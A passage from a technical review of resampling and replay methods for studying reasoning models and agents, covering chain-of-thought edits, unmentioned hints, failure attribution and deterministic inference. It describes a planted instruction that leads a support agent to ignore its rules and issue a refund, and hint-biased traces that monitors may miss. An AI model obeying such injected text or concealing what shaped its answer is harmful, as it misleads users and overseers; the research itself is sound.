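In maths, the model ignored resampled edits most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

In conference slides from 2026, they explain the weakness of off-policy edits by saying that the model treats the text as "not me" or "not relevant". *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for choosing between these explanations. Four open models detected changes only slightly better than chance, even after a warning that someone might have changed the trace. They did about as well on other models' traces as on their own. When told that someone had inserted a step, they could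 find irrelevant insertions 42.5–89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. This favours "not relevant", though a model might react to unfamiliar text without being able to report it.

Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. One hand-written edit was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to almost anything. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", rejected a particular idea about getting the executive's passcode. A fairer comparison would use hand-written sentences that are just as specific.

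Hand-written edits are still the right choice for some questions. Jia and Mu point out that agents often read text they didn't write, such as tool outputs and retrieved documents. A researcher concerned about false search results should insert one, even if the model would be unlikely to write it.

### Hints the trace never mentions

A trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and drew 100 continuations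 each time.

The longer the copied text was, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had thus left a bias in the text that still affected the answer after the researchers removed the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and doubt that a monitor could find a single lie in such a trace. With a hint, the models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so they may have questioned their reasoning less.

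The gradual rise is weaker evidence about hints than it looks, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. Any trace containing arguments for B should make B more likely, whether or not a hint prompted it. Copying traces that ended in the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the pattern is specific to hints.

### Outcomes settled early

Resampling can also show when a decision becomes fixed. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether four open reasoning models refuse or comply with harmful and harmless requests. They drew eight traces per request, cut each off at several points, and drew eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of refusals after a cut, 4q(1 − q) measures how undecided the outcome still is. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when refusal and compliance are equally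 likely. After the first 20% of the trace, the average of this measure was already below 0.2, its value when q is about 5% or 95%.

The traces often appear undecided long after that. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and drew 100 responses from just before and just after each switch. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of the responses from before the switch already agreed.

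Some of this is expected, since many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. But turning the reasoning off left the majority decision unchanged on 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where reasoning did change the decision, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

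## Finding the step that made an agent fail

A complete log of the actions and text in an agent's failed run often doesn't show the developer which step to fix. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it, and writes a polite confirmation. Because the decision came at the second step and the refund at the third, a developer who examined only the refund call would learn little about why it happened.

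Shah models a run as a structural causal model with four kinds of variable:

- the state sₖ, which is everything the agent sees before step k: its instructions, its list of tools and all messages so far
- the action aₖ, which the language model draws at random from its probabilities π(· | sₖ)
- the result oₖ that the tool or environment returns
- the outcome y, a score between 0 and 1 for the whole run

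Each action and its result become part of the next state, so one bad decision can shape everything after it.

### Judges that only read the transcript

The easiest way to find the responsible step is to have a language model identify it from the log. The Who&When benchmark tests this on failed runs of multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the "decisive error" in each run, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

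According to Shah, the best accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure was about 14% when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Some later models did better. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, when shown the correct answer to the agent's task, named the right step in 17% of runs from a hand-crafted system and 41% of runs from automatically built ones. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on the benchmark falls from around 15% for runs of 10 steps to nearly 0 for runs of about 100.

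The judges' answers differ from the labels partly because many of the labels are doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly, so either could be responsible for the failure. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain, but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

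*Who&When Pro* (2026) gets its labels by experiment instead. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts an error, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the pipeline keeps only the insertions that turn success into failure. The result is 12,326 failed runs, each with a known error at a known step.

Inserting errors is much better than asking people to imagine what a correction would have done, but chance can still produce wrong labels. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time after a harmless insertion and 90% of the time after a harmful one. If half of the insertions are harmless and each gets one continuation, a quarter of the failures that the benchmark keeps will have the wrong label (0.15 out of 0.15 + 0.45). Repeating the continuation with and without the error would catch most of these mislabeled failures. The design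 also means that each failure starts with one inserted error, which may not be how agents usually fail.

### Redrawing a step

Shah's tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, works on the failures that agents produce themselves. It changes one step of a recorded run and lets the agent continue from there. It has five interventions:

- do_resample draws the action again from the same model in the same state.
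- do_action forces a chosen action.
- do_observation replaces a tool's result.
- do_context edits the history that the agent sees.
- do_policy hands the rest of the run to another model.

In the refund case, do_context could delete the planted instruction and do_action could make the agent refuse. But to find the responsible step, the tool uses do_resample, which introduces only actions the agent would take by itself. It keeps all actions before step k, redraws step k, runs the agent to the end many times, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the bad outcome of the real run. As with redrawn sentences in a reasoning trace, the result is an average over new continuations.

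Redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the support agent decides on a refund 40% of the time, regardless of how it looked up the order. Once it has decided, it issues the refund 95% of the time and otherwise reverses the decision.

| Step | Chance of a refund when redrawn from here | Effect of redrawing | Effect minus the next step's effect |
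|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 38% | 62 points | 0 points |
| 2. Decides on a refund | 38% | 62 points | 57 points |
| 3. Issues the refund | 95% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 4. Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

Looking up the order has no influence on the refund, but it appears to matter exactly as much as the decision because redrawing the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide differently.

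Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. The idea is that this is the last step where redrawing can still rescue the run. In the table, it should be step 2.

Whether the effect of step 3, which issued the refund, is clear depends on the number of reruns. With an ordinary 95% bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, the effect becomes clear once at least four reruns avoid the refund. With 20 reruns per step, this happens only about 2% of the time, so the rule nearly always chooses the decision. With 200, it happens about 99% of the time, so the rule nearly always chooses step 3. Adding reruns for the same agent therefore makes the experiment more careful but leads to the answer that Shah wanted to avoid.

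With unlimited reruns, the rule would find the last step at which the agent had any chance of avoiding the failure. That step is meaningful, but it isn't what most developers mean by the cause. Requiring a minimum effect, such as 20 points, would make the chosen step stabilize with more reruns. The threshold would be arbitrary, but the developer would have chosen it openly.

### Where the chance of success drops

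The last column of the table avoids the problem in another way, by comparing neighbouring steps. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t. The loss at step t is

V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

In a failed run, the effect of redrawing a step is the chance of success from just before it, so each loss is the difference between two neighbouring effects. The losses add up to the chance of success at the start, which is 62% here, and the loss from looking up the order is zero. More reruns make the estimated losses more precise without shifting the blame to later steps.

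Shen and colleagues measured this on 47 failed runs of a coding agent trying to fix real software bugs. They restarted the agent about 331 times per run, from many different points, and checked each attempt with the task's own tests. The largest drop in success rate typically came early, 28% of the way through the run, and often at a step that looked harmless, such as reading a file. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. The agent wrote the faulty code later, much as the support agent issued the refund after deciding on it.

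They then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step with the largest loss. The test is harsh because the largest loss is hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so those runs hardly had a decisive step.

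Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the steps that the judges named. The chance didn't fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 20 percentage points or more at only four. With 16 continuations on each side, the standard error can be as large as 18 points, so a real loss of 10 points would look like no loss about a third of the time. But judges who were good at finding harmful steps would have named far more than four with large drops. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop at five of ten steps. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

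In practice, the exact step may not matter much. Shen and colleagues also look for a point of no return, which is the first step from which the chance of success is below 15%, with 95% confidence at each later measured point. More reruns bring this estimate closer to the step where the chance actually falls below 15%. Shah's rule lacks this property because it has no fixed threshold.

They also looked for points where starting again, with only the remaining steps available, would succeed more often than continuing. In 240 real restarts at such points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. They calculated that restarting wherever a judge saw a mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3–8 percentage points, partly because it would also have interrupted runs that were going well.

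In some failures, no step before the end makes success impossible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay found such a step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the others, the agent could still have succeeded.

### When two steps fail together

Suppose a run fails only if two independent steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3. In one run, both do. We can hold either step at the bad value it actually took and redraw the other.

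| Steps held at their actual values | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of them | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Redrawing one step while holding the other lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, but holding both steps raises the chance of failure by only 0.91, from 0.09 to 1. If we instead measure each step's effect while redrawing the other, holding the step raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3. Each effect is then 0.21, and the two add up to 0.42, which is less than 0.91.

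The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each step's contribution over the orders in which we could hold the steps. The step we hold first adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the step we hold second adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455, and together they add up to 0.91.

Shen and colleagues' losses also add up to 0.91, but they depend on the order of events. The earlier step gets 0.21 and the later one 0.7, even though the two are interchangeable. These losses are right for finding when the run was lost, but they are a poor guide to how much each step contributed.

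A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible sets of held steps, so Causal Agent Replay estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of orders. On a synthetic model with these two steps and an irrelevant third, it gave 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909. The individual values are stronger evidence that the estimator works than the sum is, because the contributions in any one order always add up to the difference between holding every step and holding none.

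Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Shah validated the tool only on two small synthetic models. One of these models has three steps, and the tool correctly identified the middle one as decisive. The refund agent is a demonstration with mock tools.

Steps in real agents depend on each other, which causes a problem these tests can't reveal. To compute a Shapley value, the tool must sometimes hold a late action fixed while it redraws an earlier one. In the refund example, this means forcing the agent to issue the refund even after it decides to refuse. The chance of a refund is 0.38 with neither step held, 0.95 with only the decision held, and 1 whenever the refund call is held. The decision gets ((0.95 − 0.38) + (1 − 1))/2 = 0.285, while the refund call gets ((1 − 0.38) + (1 − 0.95))/2 = 0.335, so the step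 that merely carried out the decision gets more of the blame. Shapley values are therefore better suited to steps that contribute separately, such as two independent checks that both missed an error, than to a decision and its execution.

Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect would require using the same random numbers in the original and redrawn runs, which is hard once their texts have diverged.

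### Supplying the right action

AgenTracer asks whether a better action would have saved the run. Its procedure for a failed run is:

1. Give a language model the whole run, any error messages and the correct solution.
2. Starting at the first step, have it propose a small correction that doesn't give away the full solution.
3. Put in the corrected action and simulate the rest of the run.
4. If the run now succeeds, label this step as the decisive error and stop. Otherwise, go on to the next step.

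This is close to the benchmark's definition of a decisive error, but it measures something different from redrawing. A step can be decisive here even if the agent would hardly ever have taken the better action, because the help comes from a model that has the answer. A decisive step also needn't contain a mistake, since a good hint at step 1 might rescue a run that went wrong at step 10.

Lucky successes also make the labels too early. The algorithm tries one correction at each step in order and stops at the first success. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and the run has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck after a pointless correction at any earlier step. The search then stops before step 10 with probability 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. Rerunning each correction several times, and comparing the success rate with that of reruns that resample the same step without a correction, would show how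 much the correction itself helped.

Zhang and colleagues used this procedure, and also inserted errors into successful runs, to label more than 2,000 runs, then trained a small language model on them. When given the correct answer to each task, the model named the right step in 21% of the hand-crafted system's runs on Who&When and 43% of the other runs, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. Its feedback also raised the scores of three agent systems by 4.8–14.2%. These gains are better evidence that the model is useful than its agreement with doubtful labels.

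### Editing and resuming

DoVer tests possible repairs instead of trying to find a single responsible step. It splits a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and asks a language model what went wrong in each one. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction from the agent in charge, restores the saved state at that point, and resumes the run three times. If at least two of the three succeed, the diagnosis counts as validated.

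Resumed runs succeeded 18–28% of the time in a system of web-browsing agents, depending on the benchmark, and 49% of the time in a separate system for maths problems. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could repair the same failure. This is consistent with aiming for a repair, but not with assuming that every failure has a single cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) likewise credits a diagnosis when an intervention based on it succeeds, and notes that the intervention need not target the earliest cause.

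A run that succeeds after an edit might have succeeded without it. If resumed runs succeed 30% of the time without any edit, there is about a 22% chance that at least two out of three will succeed. Ma and colleagues' comparison methods, which only revised the answer at the end of the run, rescued none of 26 failures, but they didn't test how often resuming without an edit would have worked. Luck is probably a minor factor on the two hardest sets, where the system had solved 5 of 57 tasks at the first attempt and DoVer validated about 16% of its diagnoses. It could matter more on an easier set, where the system had solved 19 of 45 tasks and DoVer validated 35%.

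A failed repair can be just as hard to interpret. In one case, DoVer directed the web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article to find a link, but the agent had no tool for scrolling that far. Ma and colleagues counted such cases as inconclusive, not as evidence against the diagnosis. After they added the scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer repaired three runs that had been inconclusive.

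### Inferring causes from the log

Some methods look for causes without running the agent again. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the log to draw arrows showing how data passed between agents, then reverses them to get a causal graph. It uses Shapley values to estimate each agent's importance. Reversing every arrow is a strong assumption, because if one agent passes a wrong number to another and this makes the second agent's answer wrong, the cause runs in the same direction as the data.

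DCFA has a language model draw a graph of which steps depended on which, then predict how the run would have ended if a step had been corrected. This raised accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. Wang and colleagues fairly call their approach "causal-inspired", since its counterfactuals are a language model's predictions of what the agents would have done. These predictions may be good, but agreement with human labels can't show that, because the annotators were also predicting what a correction would do.

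Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should rest on a real rerun with that part changed, or on a method that reruns have validated. This seems right for a system that developers can restart, provided the restored state matches the original. Log-based methods are more useful for actions that nobody can safely repeat, such as a payment to a real customer, and for choosing which few of a hundred steps to rerun.

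## Replaying a run with the same randomness

The methods for finding an agent's mistake restart the agent from the middle of a recorded run and assume that it is in the same situation as the original. Holding the noise fixed as well requires every random influence on the original run to keep its value in the new one. Developers usually save the random seed for this purpose, but a seed can fail to reproduce a run, even at temperature 0, where the sampler uses no random numbers.

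### Why temperature 0 still gives different texts

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but it often doesn't, because rounding can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds thousands of numbers in every layer, often in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

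Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the changing order in language models is mostly not due to a graphics processor's cores finishing at different times, although people often explain it that way. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time.

The order of addition can change with the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can work out a whole sum by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial totals. The order therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, the other requests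 can also affect which sub-networks a token uses.

These effects change the logits very slightly, which matters only if two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing.

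A single changed token can change the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so a rerun under the same conditions would reproduce any particular answer less than 8% of the time.

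Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. They explain that the problem is worst for reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought and change the accuracy.

In a structural causal model, we can write the logits as ℓ = f(S, B), where S is the text so far and B is the batch. The server's operator could log B, but users have no record of the other people's traffic in it, so for them B acts as a noise variable. Rerunning a model at temperature 0 with a different prompt therefore only approximates a counterfactual, because the counterfactual should keep the original B and the rerun gets a new one.

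The same thing happens at higher temperatures, where a slight shift in the logits can change which token has the largest sum of logit and Gumbel noise. So on a shared server, even a perfect record of the sampler's noise doesn't guarantee the same text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, treats sampling noise and arithmetic differences as separate problems, with seeds for the first and other remedies for the second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of requests to OpenAI's models with fixed seeds still produced some differences, concentrated at a few token positions.

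### The price of identical output

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This removes the arrow from B to the logits, so nobody needs to record B. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical, but generation is slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

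LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, slowed it by 34% on average. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request and computes Gumbel noise from it, so repeating a request with the same seed can give the same text at temperatures above 0.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, point out that one user's wish for identical output slows down everyone else in the batch. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed identical output. Their alternative generates tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards:

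1. Run the model again on a fixed number of the new tokens, so that the order of addition is always the same.
2. Keep the tokens up to the first disagreement, and take the next token from the check.
3. Discard the remaining tokens and continue from there.

This raised the speed in the same test to 911 tokens per second. More than half of requests passed every check. The method works because disagreements are rare, though Gond and colleagues found that once two texts diverged, another disagreement usually followed almost immediately.

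Another option is to keep more digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens with the 16-bit format bfloat16, 45 with another 16-bit format and none with 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to avoid near-ties. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the share of answers that depended on the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Retraining doesn't help replay a past run, because it produces a different model.

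For one model, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16, it changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the steps. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

### The right seed in the wrong place

An agent's environment may also use random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether saving and restoring an environment preserves its randomness. In their simulated tasks, a program fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, which fail at random in 5% or 20% of calls. They studied 24 saved states, taken at two points in the short and long versions of six kinds of task.

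To check each saved state, they restored five copies and compared their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. This check caught all 45 small changes that they made on purpose. A fixed program that knew the correct answers then continued from each state. No language model took part, so any difference between two continuations came from the environment.

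The table shows how many of the 24 continuations differed from the live run, the original run that never stopped. Each state had its own seed.

| How they recreated the state | 5% of calls fail | 20% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Running everything again from the start with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating the recorded steps up to that point with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring the saved state and setting the same seed | 9 | 20 |
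| Restoring the saved state and the generator's position | 0 | 0 |

The saved state included everything about the task but not the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. For example, the toy generator turns the seed 3 into 0.125, 0.8125, 0.25 and 0.4375. Suppose a call fails if its number is below 0.2. A live run makes two calls before the save, so its third call gets 0.25 and succeeds. A restored copy with the seed 3 starts the sequence again, so the third call gets 0.125 and fails.

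Five restored copies would all get 0.125 and so agree. In the experiment, copies with the same seed did agree in all 24 states at both failure rates. Comparing the copies with each other could not reveal the fault because every copy had it. Without a seed, the copies had disagreed in 17 of the 24 states at one failure rate and 22 at the other, so setting a seed hid the only symptom this comparison could detect.

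Reusing the seed also reproduced the live run only slightly better than fresh noise would. With the reused seed, the continuations differed from the live run in 38% of states at the lower failure rate and 83% at the higher one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that two unrelated sequences of failures would differ in about 45% of states at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one.

The final grade was the same in every comparison because the program repeated a failed call, up to ten times per slot, so failures only made a run longer. Even with 20% of calls failing, ten failures in a row would happen about once in ten million slots. A language model might react to a failed call by choosing another tool or giving up, which could change the grade, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure this.

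### Exact replay or equal distributions

Replay is exact if a restored run, given the same noise, matches the original at every step. A weaker requirement is that, under fresh noise, the restored state leads to each outcome with the same probability as the original state.

Suppose an agent issued a refund, and we ask whether this particular run would have ended well if the agent had asked a manager first. We need exact replay if we define the answer by holding the noise fixed. If we instead ask how often the agent would succeed from that point after asking a manager, the replayed steps only need to have the same distribution as the original process. Shah redraws steps, and Shen and colleagues use drops in the chance of success. Both approaches rely on averages of this sort, so they don't need exact replay.

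For exact replay, every copy must start from the generator's saved position, but for an average, every copy needs fresh noise, because 20 reruns with the same noise are one rerun counted 20 times. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a version of this problem when they used a single seed for all 24 states, which produced only four different patterns of failure in the live runs.

Averaging also can't correct a state that the program restores wrongly every time. If every restored copy had lost its login, for example, more reruns would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong success rate. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train coding agents, tested a roughly symmetrical error by deliberately replacing the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs from other reruns. The agents' performance declined only gradually, and averaging two replays instead of using one recovered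 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers who blame an agent's behaviour on something in its history should report a replay certificate. The certificate measures how well a restored, unedited run agrees with the live run or with one rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps. For a claim about a single run, it gives the rate of exact agreement under the same noise. For a claim about averages, it shows that a named measure, such as the success rate, differs by less than a margin chosen beforehand. The researchers should also show that their test can detect a known fault.

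This is a reasonable standard, but a certificate for averages can require many runs. If both success rates are near 50%, estimating their difference to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 runs on each side. Exact agreement takes fewer runs to check, but a certificate covers only the conditions of the test. The 24 perfect matches come from one simple program that calls tools in a fixed way, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp say these matches don't prove the saved state is complete.

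*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that a restored state can pass several checks and still differ from the original. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. In one version, they set the seed once at the start. In the other, they reset it to the same value before every interaction. The table shows how many runs matched the archive.

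| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and grade | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and grade | 66 | 70 |
| Grade only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the extra mismatches in the first row involved only the text about when a login would expire, so a developer who required identical text would reject many runs whose final data were correct.

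In one run, both versions passed all three checks, but their random number generators were in different states. Liu and Lu then asked each version for a password-reset code. The visible replies were the same, but the databases no longer matched. When they set both generators to the same state before the request, the databases matched.

That run also contained 20 logins. When the seed was set once, each login got a different access token, a code that proves the user has logged in. When the seed was reset each time, all 20 logins got the same token, as in the archived run. Liu and Lu then added a logout at the end, and it cancelled the first login's token only if all the logins shared the same token. Neither the printed output nor the database had shown this difference.

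Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. When they used a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. The test was small, and the company may have ignored the seed. Some services also don't let users choose the temperature. According to the model marketplace OpenRouter, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores that setting.

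Shah's tool solves part of this problem by recording the model's replies and treating them as the random input. Developers can then repeat a run exactly up to the step they want to change. Once they change it, the model receives new text, for which there is no recorded reply. Developers also can't recover the exact token noise from the old reply, so from that step on, those who use hosted models can normally measure only averages.

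### Noise that belongs to an event

Restoring the random number generator's position is enough to repeat a run unchanged. After an intervention, the new run may use a different number of random draws than the original, and draws at the same position in the sequence are then used for different events in the two runs.

Suppose an agent searches the web and then makes a payment, with random numbers coming from the toy generator with seed 3. The search fails if its number is below 0.2, and the payment fails if its number is below 0.3. After a failed search, the program draws another number to decide how long to wait. In the original run, the search gets 0.125 and fails, the wait uses 0.8125, and the payment gets 0.25 and fails.

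Now we replace the search tool with a better one that fails only when its number is below 0.1. The search gets 0.125 again and succeeds, so we don't draw a waiting time. The payment gets 0.8125 and succeeds. The better search tool seems to have made the payment succeed, although the two are unrelated.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* analyses an example with the same structure, in which vaccinating one person changes whether an unrelated person gets infected. In our example, let F be 1 if the search fails and 0 if it succeeds. The payment uses number 2 + F in the random sequence, so the program contains an unintended arrow from the search to the payment. Estimates of average effects are still unbiased, but the pairs of runs are no longer counterfactuals of each other, and comparing them can be less precise than comparing runs with independent noise.

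The solution is to compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

U = g(seed, event).

Here g is a fixed function that turns its inputs into a number that looks random. The payment then gets the number for "payment" whether or not the search failed, and the number for "waiting time" goes unused if there is no wait. A simple test is to add a step that draws a random number and doesn't use it. If the outcome changes, the program is still assigning noise by position.

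Events that should be independent must have different names. Resetting the seed before every interaction also stops earlier draws from shifting later ones, but it gives every interaction the same random numbers, which is how 20 logins came to share one token. Including the step number in the name would avoid this.

*CrashGym* (2026), a simulated stock market for testing agents, computes each random number from its category, the step, the market participant and the draw's index, so runs with different interventions get identical random inputs. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* that matching the random numbers across disease simulations reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold in some applications.

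Someone still has to decide which events in two runs count as the same event. Software can't do this because the decision depends on what the noise represents. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* gives the example of a patient who sees a different health worker in the imagined run. The noise could belong to the appointment, in which case it stays the same, or to the pairing of patient and health worker, in which case it changes.

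Suppose an agent's web search timed out. If the event is named by its step number, a different search at that step would get the same random number. If it is named by the query, the same query would get that number at any step. Naming by step makes more sense if the network was down at that moment, and naming by query makes more sense if the query itself was hard to answer. With more detailed names, the two runs share less noise. For a language model's tokens, including the whole text so far in the name would amount to Beckers's rule.

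Developers can name events this way only where they control the source of the random numbers, as in a simulator or their own sampler. A live website doesn't accept a seed, but developers can save its reply and reuse it if the imagined agent makes the same request. For a new request, they need a fresh reply or a model of how the website would have responded.

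## Dropout masks and training seeds

A replay changes something in a run without changing the trained model. But training is also random, and a different seed would have produced a different model. Anyone who asks how a training example affected a model has to decide whether to hold this randomness fixed.

### Dropout as a noise variable

A neural network consists of units, each of which computes one number from its inputs. At each training step, dropout sets a new random selection of these outputs to 0, selecting each with some probability, often 0.5. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) traces dropout to 2012, when researchers introduced it to stop networks from memorizing their training data instead of learning patterns that also hold for new data.

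In a structural causal model, each unit gets its own noise variable. If hᵢ is what unit i would normally pass on, its output is

yᵢ = mᵢ × hᵢ, where mᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

The mask consists of the values of m for all units. *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (Shen and Cremers, 2020) also represents dropout by adding a random variable with two possible values for each unit. Dropout sets m at random, whereas a researcher who disables a unit to see what it does sets its m to 0 by intervention.

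The same weights can belong to three different systems:

- The training network draws a new mask at every step. These masks have a lasting effect, because the weights change in response to them.
- The deployed network has no mask. It multiplies each unit's output by q, to approximate the average over all masks.
- Monte Carlo dropout keeps drawing masks after training. It runs the same input many times and takes the spread of the outputs as a measure of the network's uncertainty.

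Shen and Cremers show that the deployed network's scaling follows from averaging over the masks if the calculations after the mask are roughly linear. They often aren't. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(m₁ − m₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Both of its inputs are 1, and dropout keeps each with probability 0.5, so the four masks are equally likely.

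| Mask (m₁, m₂) | Output | Output without the first input | Output without the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over masks | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deployed network | ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | ReLU(−0.5) = 0 | ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 |

Removing the first input lowers the average over masks from 0.25 to 0 but makes no difference to the deployed network. Removing the second input raises the average by 0.25 and the deployed network's output by 0.5. So a study of the deployed network would correctly find that the first input doesn't matter, while a study of Monte Carlo dropout would correctly find that both inputs matter equally.

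We can also ask whether a single pass with dropout on that output 0 would have output 1 without the second input. Three masks fit the observed 0, and only one of them gives a 1 when we remove the second input, so the probability is 1/3. In a fresh pass without the second input, the probability of a 1 would be 1/2. If the program saved the mask, we know the answer for certain. Dropout is an unusually easy case for counterfactuals because each noise variable belongs to a particular unit and acts on it in the same way whatever the input is.

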